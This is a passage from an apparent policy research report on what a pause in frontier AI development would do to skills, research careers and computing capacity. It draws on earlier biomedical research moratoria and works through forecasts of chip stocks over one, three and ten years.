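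Something like the Fogbank problem could still occur. A training program may work only because of a quirk in one generation of chips or one version of a software library, and nobody will notice until the quirk is gone. New chips would probably keep arriving during a pause, so a lab that resumed after three years would be running old code on unfamiliar machines. Newcomers could also learn what happened in past runs from the logs more reliably than they could learn which of many unusual readings need attention during a new one.

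Existing models could fill some of these gaps if people are still allowed to run them. A model can search years of logs, explain old code and adapt it to new hardware. Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue in *Fading Memories* that older rule-based software stores an organization's knowledge in a stable form, but that machine learning systems bring new risks because their predictions depend on historical data. A model trained before the pause would reflect the methods in use at the time, and a team that had handed its work over to the model might no longer be able to tell when the advice was out of date.

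Old skills lose value when methods change quickly. Much of the practical advice in Meta's logbook was obsolete within a few years, even without a pause. If researchers found better methods through small experiments during a pause, both experienced and inexperienced teams would have to learn to use them in large runs.

AI labs could also relearn much faster than reactor builders. A large training run takes months, so a lab could begin its third run before a reactor crew had finished the foundations. If a lab forgot at Benkard's rate for three years and then needed 61 percent more labor for its first run, the extra labor would be a minor expense for a company that spends much more on computers than on staff. Failed runs that tied up a large cluster for weeks would cost more, and they might offset some of the lab's savings from chips getting cheaper during the pause.

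The worst losses of tacit knowledge would probably happen outside the labs, in work that is more like building reactors. Stacking memory chips, tuning a new fab and assembling gas turbines all depend on large teams with physical skills, and on suppliers that can disappear. Other customers would keep most of those teams in practice, but not the teams on specialized lines that serve only AI.

A government that wanted to keep the option of resuming could copy Stockpile Stewardship and pay researchers to do training runs just below the limit and safety work on existing models. This would keep the researchers in practice, including any who might want to break the agreement. A government that wanted to make frontier training harder to resume could instead let the teams scatter, as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for weapons designers. This would achieve much less for AI than for weapons, because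 a bomb maker who recovers the design still has to produce the plutonium, while anyone who has kept a copy of a trained model can run it the same day.

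## Biomedical research pauses and what they did to scientists and funding

Scientists and governments have several times halted or limited biomedical research because they thought it was dangerous or wrong, even though the work was going well. Countries mostly stopped building nuclear reactors, by contrast, because nobody ordered them. The biomedical pauses are the closest precedents for a pause on AI, although each covered a small field and most restricted only government funding.

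| Halt | Expected length | Actual length | What scientists could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from July 1974 | Until a conference in early 1975 | Seven months, then strict rules | Any experiment outside two listed types |
| US limits on stem cell funding, from August 2001 | No end date | Seven years and seven months | Federally funded work on existing cell lines, and most work with state or private money |
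| Bird flu transmission studies, from January 2012 | 60 days | One year | All other influenza research |
| US funding pause on enhanced viruses, from October 2014 | About a year | Three years and two months | Surveillance, studies of natural viruses, and projects with an exemption |

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg's group at Stanford put off one such experiment in 1971 because of possible risks. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, rapid advances soon overtook that decision, including one by Berg's student Janet Mertz that made the work much simpler.

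In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international conference had assessed the risks. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that many of the people doing this research were biochemists, who had less experience with biological hazards than microbiologists. The conference met at Asilomar, California, on February 24–27, 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into binding rules for the work it funded.

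The moratorium itself seems to have done scientists little harm. It lasted seven months, much less than most grants, and researchers had other experiments to do and knew roughly when the conference would meet. The rules that followed affected them more. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to a British military laboratory with the required level of containment, and its experiment there failed. Genentech, a new company, succeeded first by using artificially made DNA, which the strictest rules did not cover.

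Some local governments were stricter than the NIH. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, considered a complete ban before adopting its own strict rules, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*. In 1982 the biotechnology company Biogen was still negotiating with the city over a pilot plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the scale the rules allowed. Even so, Cambridge became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology.

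The field grew very fast after the moratorium. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that it had used bacteria to make human insulin. When the company went public in October 1980, its share price more than doubled within an hour. By then biologists were racing to copy genes from animals and people.

This growth would probably have happened anyway. Scientists had first copied a gene this way only in 1973, so the moratorium interrupted a field that hardly existed and postponed little work. A surge of postponed work should have come in 1975 and 1976, but the surge came later, after two groups published fast ways to read DNA in 1977 and the NIH began to relax its rules. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the relaxation to a better understanding of the risks. The strict guidelines that AI Impacts cites as an example of an incompletely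 lifted ban therefore kept their original form for only a few years.

### The shortfall in stem cell research

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any kind of cell in the body, but scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush decided that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines but not on new ones. The decision also opened the first clear route to federal funding for this work, so its effect was not obvious in advance. Barack Obama lifted the limit on March 9, 2009.

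In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect by estimating what American scientists would have published without the limit. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many later papers cited them each year, separating those by scientists in the United States from those by scientists elsewhere. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, because American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998 and Bush's policy did not affect it. If American work fell behind foreign work in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

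By this measure, American stem cell output was 59 percent lower than expected in 2002 and 2003 and 29 percent lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was too small to distinguish from zero, so American scientists had largely caught up while the limit was still in force.

The first drop seems too early to be an effect of the policy itself. Output was already 51 percent below expectation in 2001, but Bush announced the policy only in August, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They suggest that uncertainty caused the early drop, because the new administration had put all proposals for this research on hold while it reviewed the policy. Even that explanation leaves little time for output to fall, since the disputed election ended in December 2000. If they are right, the threat of a limit can reduce research before anyone knows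 what the limit will be.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), however, concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 papers on these cells published through 2010. American institutions accounted for 34 percent, the same as their share in RNA interference and slightly more than their share in other stem cell research.

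The two results can both be right, because scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, and even a severe shortfall in 2002 and 2003 would hardly change a total that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag. The limit seems to have held American scientists back for a few years while the field was small, but they recovered in time for most of its growth.

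Countries with stricter policies did much worse. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, whose laws or customs constrained the research itself. From 1999 to 2010, these countries produced only 11 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of papers on other stem cells. A binding pause on AI would resemble their rules more than Bush's, which left scientists free to look for another funder.

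### Who replaced the federal money

Researchers at the richest universities were the first to find other funders. At the top 25 American universities, research output was about 33 percent below the expected level on average but recovered almost completely after 2003. The average shortfall at other American institutions was about 46 percent, and output there had only partly recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006.

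State money arrived too late to start the recovery. In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects. California voters had approved $3 billion in 2004, but lawsuits delayed most of it. Vakili and colleagues put total state support at $250 million in 2007, nearly three times the $88 million that the NIH spent on this research the next year. Furman and colleagues point out that much of the state money had not yet reached laboratories. From about 2007, output rose in the states that had begun funding early and fell in those that offered nothing.

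Private money was also awkward to use, because a scientist with federal grants had to keep work on the newer cells physically separate. That could mean a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other work.

Some scientists moved abroad, but the evidence is mostly about individuals. The best-known, Roger Pedersen, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England. He announced the move in July 2001, before Bush made his decision. Far more scientists stayed and worked with foreign partners. Almost 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, and papers of this kind fell behind only in 2001. Americans chose partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as partners in constrained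 ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

NIH spending on the research did not jump when the limit ended. It rose from $88 million in 2008 to about $125 million in 2010, excluding temporary stimulus money. Scientists had already caught up by other means, and since 2007 they had been able to make similar cells from adult skin, without embryos. A long limit gives people time to find substitutes for whatever it restricts, so less work is waiting when it ends.

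### Two halts in virus research

In 2011 two teams reported experiments that made a deadly bird flu virus, H5N1, spread more easily between mammals. Critics feared an accident or misuse. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. They later extended the halt, which lasted twelve months in total (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). By the time it ended, the US government had drafted rules for funding such work.

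In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents with dangerous microbes. On October 17 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. Officials planned to spend 12 months on a new policy (HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014)), but the pause lasted 38 months, until December 19, 2017.

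The pause directly affected very few projects. According to *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), the NIH institute that funds most of this research sent letters about 18 grants and contracts at at least 14 institutions. It had issued 1,008 grants in 2013 alone. The final count was 21 projects, 10 of which eventually received exemptions (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*).

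Most of the other 11 projects did not resume in their original form. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins called them "probably obsolete" and expected researchers who wanted to resume to submit new proposals (Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). Epstein reports that only two of the frozen projects went through the review that replaced the pause, and officials approved both with changes. Some of the rest may have continued in a form that did not need the review. Ending the pause after three years evidently did not lead to a rush of delayed experiments.

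Officials evaluated only two more proposals under the new review by 2024, approving the less risky part of one and rejecting the other. The small number surprised people who had helped write the policy. It is hard to say how much research scientists had given up, because officials may have missed some projects that should have been reviewed. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 said their institution did research that might produce such viruses.

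### Scientists who changed the subject

Some researchers lost time on work that the pause was not meant to cover. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told a federal advisory board that the NIH had ordered a halt to projects that included tracking ordinary flu viruses (KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014)). Andrew Pekosz at Johns Hopkins had to suspend all laboratory work on seasonal flu, and Christopher Brooke in Illinois waited several months for a grant to study a strain he considered low-risk (Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024)).

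Virologist Troy Sutton's troubles lasted long after the pause. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald, Sutton had just finished a set of bird flu studies when the pause began, and told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. He stayed and opened a laboratory at Pennsylvania State University in 2017. The next year he proposed new bird flu experiments. The special review panel was satisfied in February 2020, but by that summer people were arguing over whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory, and the NIH declined to fund the plan. In September 2021 the NIH funded a safer version, which Sutton considered less informative. He has since stopped proposing experiments of this kind.

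Sutton therefore stayed in virology but gave up the restricted subject, and other researchers describe similar choices. Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous viruses when she started her own lab in 2015. Nearly two dozen virologists told the Times about a general retreat from sensitive experiments. Nobody seems to have counted how many left virology, and reporters probably heard most from people with complaints. Critics of the research, such as the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, consider part of the retreat a reasonable response to the risks.

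Uncertainty about the rules seems to have discouraged people at least as much as the rules themselves. Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, told Undark that trainees suffer most, because enforcement can change two or three years into a project and leave them unsure whether they can publish. Delay can also hurt a project's chances of funding. One team applied for money in February 2022 to study mutations in the Covid-19 virus. Officials rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long.

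Another pause began on May 5, 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had a new policy. He gave its science office 120 days to write one, but the office missed the deadline. By the summer, the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the order, including some on tuberculosis, so the new pause reached further than the one in 2014. Officials had spent years preparing a stricter review policy that was due to take effect the day after the order, and laboratories that had planned for it had to wait for new rules.

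### Gene therapy after 1999

Investors can abandon a field even when governments let most of it continue. Gene therapy treats disease by delivering working genes into a patient's cells. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the university's other gene therapy trials in January 2000. Three years later it temporarily suspended almost 30 trials elsewhere because children in a French trial had developed leukemia.

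No general ban followed, and researchers around the world kept starting roughly 80 to 120 trials a year through the 2000s. But large drug companies and venture investors mostly stayed away for more than a decade. Gelsinger's death was one reason, but biotechnology shares also crashed in 2000 along with internet shares, and the early treatments had rarely worked.

Universities and hospitals preserved much of the expertise. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania trial, agreed not to run human trials until 2010. Meanwhile, his laboratory searched for safer viruses to carry the genes, and one that it found became the basis of Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease. The company Avigen gave up a hemophilia program in the mid-2000s, but the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had already set up a center to continue such research. The center's work led to the FDA's first approval of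 a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017.

Gene therapy trials began to succeed between about 2008 and 2011, and investment then returned. European regulators approved a gene therapy in 2012, several companies went public from 2013, and Novartis paid $8.7 billion for the developer of Zolgensma in 2018. Funding for neural networks also followed results in the 1980s. AI funding would be hard to revive this way if a pause prevented anyone from producing the results.

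### When a grant arrives late

Each of these halts affected too few people for anyone to measure what happened to their careers, but ordinary delays in funding affect many more. The R01, the most common type of NIH grant, lasts four or five years, after which the scientist can apply to renew it. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, found that more than a fifth of successful renewals between 2005 and 2018 followed a funding gap of more than 30 days. They linked university payrolls to tax records and compared people in laboratories that had these gaps with people in similar laboratories whose money came on time.

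In laboratories that depended on a single R01 grant, a funding gap raised the share of people without a job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent, for at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but there was no effect among faculty. About half of the additional people without American jobs had left the country, and most of those who stopped working in the United States published less or not at all. People who stayed in American jobs earned 20 percent less than their counterparts.

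These losses are modest, since about 97 of every 100 people would have had the same employment status without the gap. But they came from a delay that often lasted only weeks, in laboratories that eventually got their money. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, partly because people in a laboratory don't know during a gap whether its grant will be renewed, so they start looking for other work at once. One scientist told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came.

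Laboratories with more than one R01 grant lost nobody because of a funding gap. An AI lab that could still earn money from customers during a pause would resemble them, while one that relied on investors would be more like a laboratory with a single grant. The comparison also suggests junior staff would go first. They are easier to replace than senior researchers in the short run, but a field that loses them will later lack experienced people.

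The cuts of 2025 were a much larger shock. The NIH terminated more than 2,000 grants in the first half of the year, though courts ordered it to restore some. Agencies also dismissed staff, cut off funding to particular universities and tried to limit what they pay toward universities' overheads, while the State Department revoked student visas (AAU). *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. A third of those who had been planning careers in academic research had changed their minds (Harvard Gazette, *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.*, 2026).

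These figures record what people intended in an alarming spring, and many may since have stayed. There is some evidence that they were serious. *Nature* reported that scientists in the United States sent 32 percent more applications for jobs abroad through its careers site in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier. Still, the fall in intentions is more than three times the 6.1-point effect that Tham and colleagues measured among trainees after a real funding gap. Some of the difference is probably due to people stating plans they did not carry out. But people in Tham's study could look for work in other American laboratories that still had money, whereas in 2025 many of those laboratories were cutting back too.

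## How much computing capacity would stand after one, three and ten years

Chip numbers are easier to forecast than staff numbers, because a chip stays in the stock until it breaks or its owner retires it, while a laboratory can lose people within weeks of a late grant. Next year's stock is the chips that survive from this year plus new production.

Suppose the stock of computing power is 100, fabs added 100 in the past year, and 15 percent of the stock disappears each year. After three years the stock would be:

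| Yearly production | Stock after three years |
|---|---|
| Grows 60% a year | 804 |
| Stays flat | 319 |
| Halves at once | 190 |
| Stops | 61 |

The stock would shrink in the first year only if production fell below 15, a cut of 85 percent. These are round numbers, and the real ones are a little less favorable to growth in the stock.

### The stock at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because new chips take a quarter or two to come into use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026) estimates that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the previous year. At that rate, the total sold will reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

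Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million units. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales would reach about 10 million units in the last quarter of 2026, or 40 million a year. That figure is plausible, since Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million units in the third quarter. Fabs are therefore adding new chips at a pace of about 80 units a year for every 100 units of existing stock.

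The absolute numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly extend about 1.5-fold on either side of the central estimate. The ratio of production to stock is more reliable, because an error in counting chips would usually affect both. The unit, the H100-equivalent, also measures only a chip's theoretical operations per second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that also considers memory and communication between chips, and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw compute.

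### How long an accelerator lasts

Few accelerators break. In 2024 Meta published a record of 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in their memory another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips in a year. The real loss was probably smaller, since technicians can repair or reset some faulty units.

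Companies also choose an accounting life, the number of years over which they spread a chip's cost. By 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet were using six years for servers and Meta five and a half. Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five that year because AI technology was changing quickly. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by using lives that were too long. He thought two or three years was realistic and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers used four to six years because the chips lasted that long. CoreWeave said that when the first contract for a batch of H100s ended, it rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price.

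The period over which a company spreads the cost of its chips greatly affects its reported profits, but does not directly affect how many chips exist. A company that buys $100 billion of chips reports a cost of $17 billion a year over six years, or $33 billion a year over three.

Burry's argument was about value, and chips do lose value quickly when better ones appear. Many specialized clouds charged more than $4 an hour for an H100 in 2023, compared with around $2 in 2025. But in 2026 hourly rental prices for graphics processors rose by about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI, because demand for computing power exceeded supply. That increase is hard to reconcile with a two-year life for chips, but it happened during a shortage, and a pause could bring a glut.

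A chip that rents for half as much can still do as many operations, so a fall in value reduces computing capacity only if the owner retires the chip. During a boom, owners may retire working chips to free up electricity for new ones. Leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a new chip does more than five times as much with the same power as one five years older. If few new chips arrived during a pause, owners would have less reason to replace their old ones and would keep them in use longer.

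Labs stop training their best models on a chip before they scrap it. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. That figure also reflects a market in which labs could buy better chips.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a typical life of three to six years, or a loss of 17 to 33 percent of the stock each year. A five-year life, or 20 percent, is a reasonable middle figure. An annual loss of 10 percent, close to Meta's rate of faults, is a sensible lower limit.

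### The calculation with real figures

The table starts from a stock of 100, equal to about 50 million H100s, with annual production of 80 and annual losses of 20 percent. In the rows with better chips, each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year after the first, in line with the long-run trend.

| Production | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, output grows 2.5-fold a year | 240 | about 1,470 | – |
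| Same spending, better chips | 160 | 321 | about 2,200 |
| Same output | 160 | 246 | 368 |
| Half the spending, better chips | 120 | 186 | about 1,100 |
| Half the output | 120 | 149 | 189 |
| Spending cut by 90%, better chips | 88 | 78 | 230 |
| No production | 80 | 51 | 11 |

Chip output would have to fall by 75 percent for the stock of computing capacity to stop growing in the first year. That would be a very deep cut, though chip makers' orders for new equipment fell by about 60 percent in the worst slumps.

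"Half" here means half of the pace when the pause begins. The earlier estimate, that a halt to frontier research would halve fab orders in the first year, was relative to a steeply rising trend. On current trends, fabs would deliver about 160 in 2027, and half of that is 80. Such a pause would therefore be closest to the "same output" row at first, and the stock would grow by 60 percent in a year.

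Even constant spending may be optimistic. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their operations bring in. They would need to borrow to maintain that spending, and Van Nieuwerburgh lists obsolete equipment and uncertain resale values among the risks to lenders. The dispute over chip lifetimes could therefore affect production by making lenders more cautious.

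Over three years, capacity depends most on the level of production. At a loss rate of 20 percent, capacity ends at 246 if output stays the same and at 51 if it stops. If output halves, raising the loss rate from 10 to 33 percent lowers capacity only from 181 to 114. If companies keep spending at half the old rate, better chips raise capacity from 149 to 186.

The exception is a pause in which no chips are produced, where the remaining capacity would depend entirely on how long existing chips last. Nearly nine tenths of the stock is less than two years old, so most of the losses would come late. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 87 percent of the stock would remain after three years, 62 percent after four, and none after five.

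The number of chips in use could rise after production stopped. If installation takes about three months, chips equivalent to roughly 10 million H100s will have been delivered but not yet installed at the end of 2026, and more will still be in fabs and packaging plants. Unless the rules forbade it, owners could increase their running capacity by about a quarter by installing the chips they had already received.

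### After ten years

After ten years, only 11 percent of today's chips would be left if a constant 20 percent were lost each year, and none would be left if every chip lasted five years. Nearly all the capacity would come from chips made during the pause. As long as somebody was still buying chips, the size of the stock would depend most on how fast they improved. If today's stock is 100 and spending falls to half its old level, the stock reaches 189 if chips stop improving and about 1,100 if they improve by 30 percent a year. Raising the annual loss rate from 10 to 33 percent lowers the second figure only from about 1,380 to 870.

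Steady improvement can eventually make up for a huge cut in spending. In the row with a 90 percent cut, the stock shrinks for about three years, returns to its starting level after about six, and is more than double that level by the tenth.

A gain of 30 percent a year is probably too high for a whole decade. Part of the past gain came from calculating with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI thinks the industry had used up most of the easy gains from that by 2025. A smaller market for accelerators would also fund less design work. At 15 percent a year, half the spending would give a stock of about 460.

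A ban on new accelerators could also leave the fabs making phone chips and ordinary processors. Suppose such a ban lasts ten years, manufacturing keeps improving, and AI companies then return with half their old budget. If a dollar bought 15 percent more computing capacity each year, their first full year of orders would come to 162, more than the entire stock on the day the pause began. At 30 percent, it would come to about 550. But the industry would first have to design new accelerators and rebuild the production of high-bandwidth memory, which could take several years. If the advanced fabs themselves had closed, no one could fill the orders, and the surviving 11 percent of old chips would provide most of the remaining capacity.

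Across the cases with a pause, with losses from 10 to 33 percent, the stock is between 33 million and 85 million H100-equivalents after one year and between 15 million and 185 million after three. After ten years, it could be less than 1 million or more than 1.3 billion. Uncertainty in Epoch AI's starting count widens all these ranges. The ranges also exclude war, deliberate destruction of chips, and improvements in training methods.

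### From total compute to the largest training run

A developer can't train a model on the world's whole stock of chips, because most of the chips in a training run need to be in one place or in a few places with very fast connections. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In May, its owner was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents there, which is less than 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2026.

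The largest clusters have been growing faster than total computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Since August 2024, the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A pause could reverse this, because companies that only ran models for customers would have little need for huge clusters. Total capacity could then grow while the largest possible training run stayed the same size.

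An existing site can catch up quickly if its owner replaces the chips. The Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s and draws about 1.1 gigawatts (Epoch AI). If chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, new ones after a three-year pause would give the site about 1.9 million H100-equivalents without using more electricity. Making those chips would take about five weeks of world production at half its current pace. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a new one-gigawatt AI campus at $41 billion, about two thirds of it for computing equipment, so refitting one would cost very roughly $27 billion. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year.

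The lab would also have to get chips back from other cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and five cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI). During a pause, those companies would have a strong incentive to sign long contracts with anyone who wanted the chips formerly used for research.

Suppose a lab used 60 percent of its compute for research before the pause. If its total compute grew by half during the pause, but customers were using 80 percent of it by the end, the lab would have half as much for research as before. It could still do one very large training run, since final runs used a minority of research compute in the cases Epoch AI studied. But it would have to give up many of the experiments researchers use to learn how to do that run well.

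A small stock of smuggled chips could matter more than total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even the lower figure would be enough for two or more large runs, by Barnett's estimate of what frontier training takes, if someone could gather the chips in one place.

### A team out of practice

The team running the first large job after a pause would probably waste some of the extra hardware. At the rate of forgetting that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, a factory needs 61 percent more labor after three years without production. Suppose that an AI team needed 61 percent more computing power for the same result, because of failed runs and poor settings. It would then get 62 percent as much out of each chip as before. This is a pessimistic assumption, since the lab's records and existing models would help.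 Suppose also that each four-month run closes half of the remaining shortfall.

The last two columns show useful computing power as a multiple of its level before the pause:

| Run after a three-year pause | Team's productivity | Half the output | Same spending, better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Second | 81% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Third | 91% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Fourth | 95% | 1.4 | 3.1 |

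If output had halved, the loss of skill would cancel the whole hardware gain, but only for the first run, and it would hardly matter after a year. Under Gan's square-root rule for research speed, the effect would last somewhat longer. The lab would start at about three quarters of its old speed and would recover the rest around the second run.

At Lockheed's rate, ten years without practice would raise the resources needed for the first run almost fivefold. This would reduce the 11-fold growth in the row with half the spending and better chips to a little more than twofold. With half the output and no improvement in chips, the team would start at about 40 percent of its old level. A training cap would probably cause a smaller loss, because researchers could keep practicing on models below the limit. If governments switched off the data centers, researchers could not practice and hardly anyone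 would buy new accelerators, so the worst losses of skill and hardware would tend to happen together.
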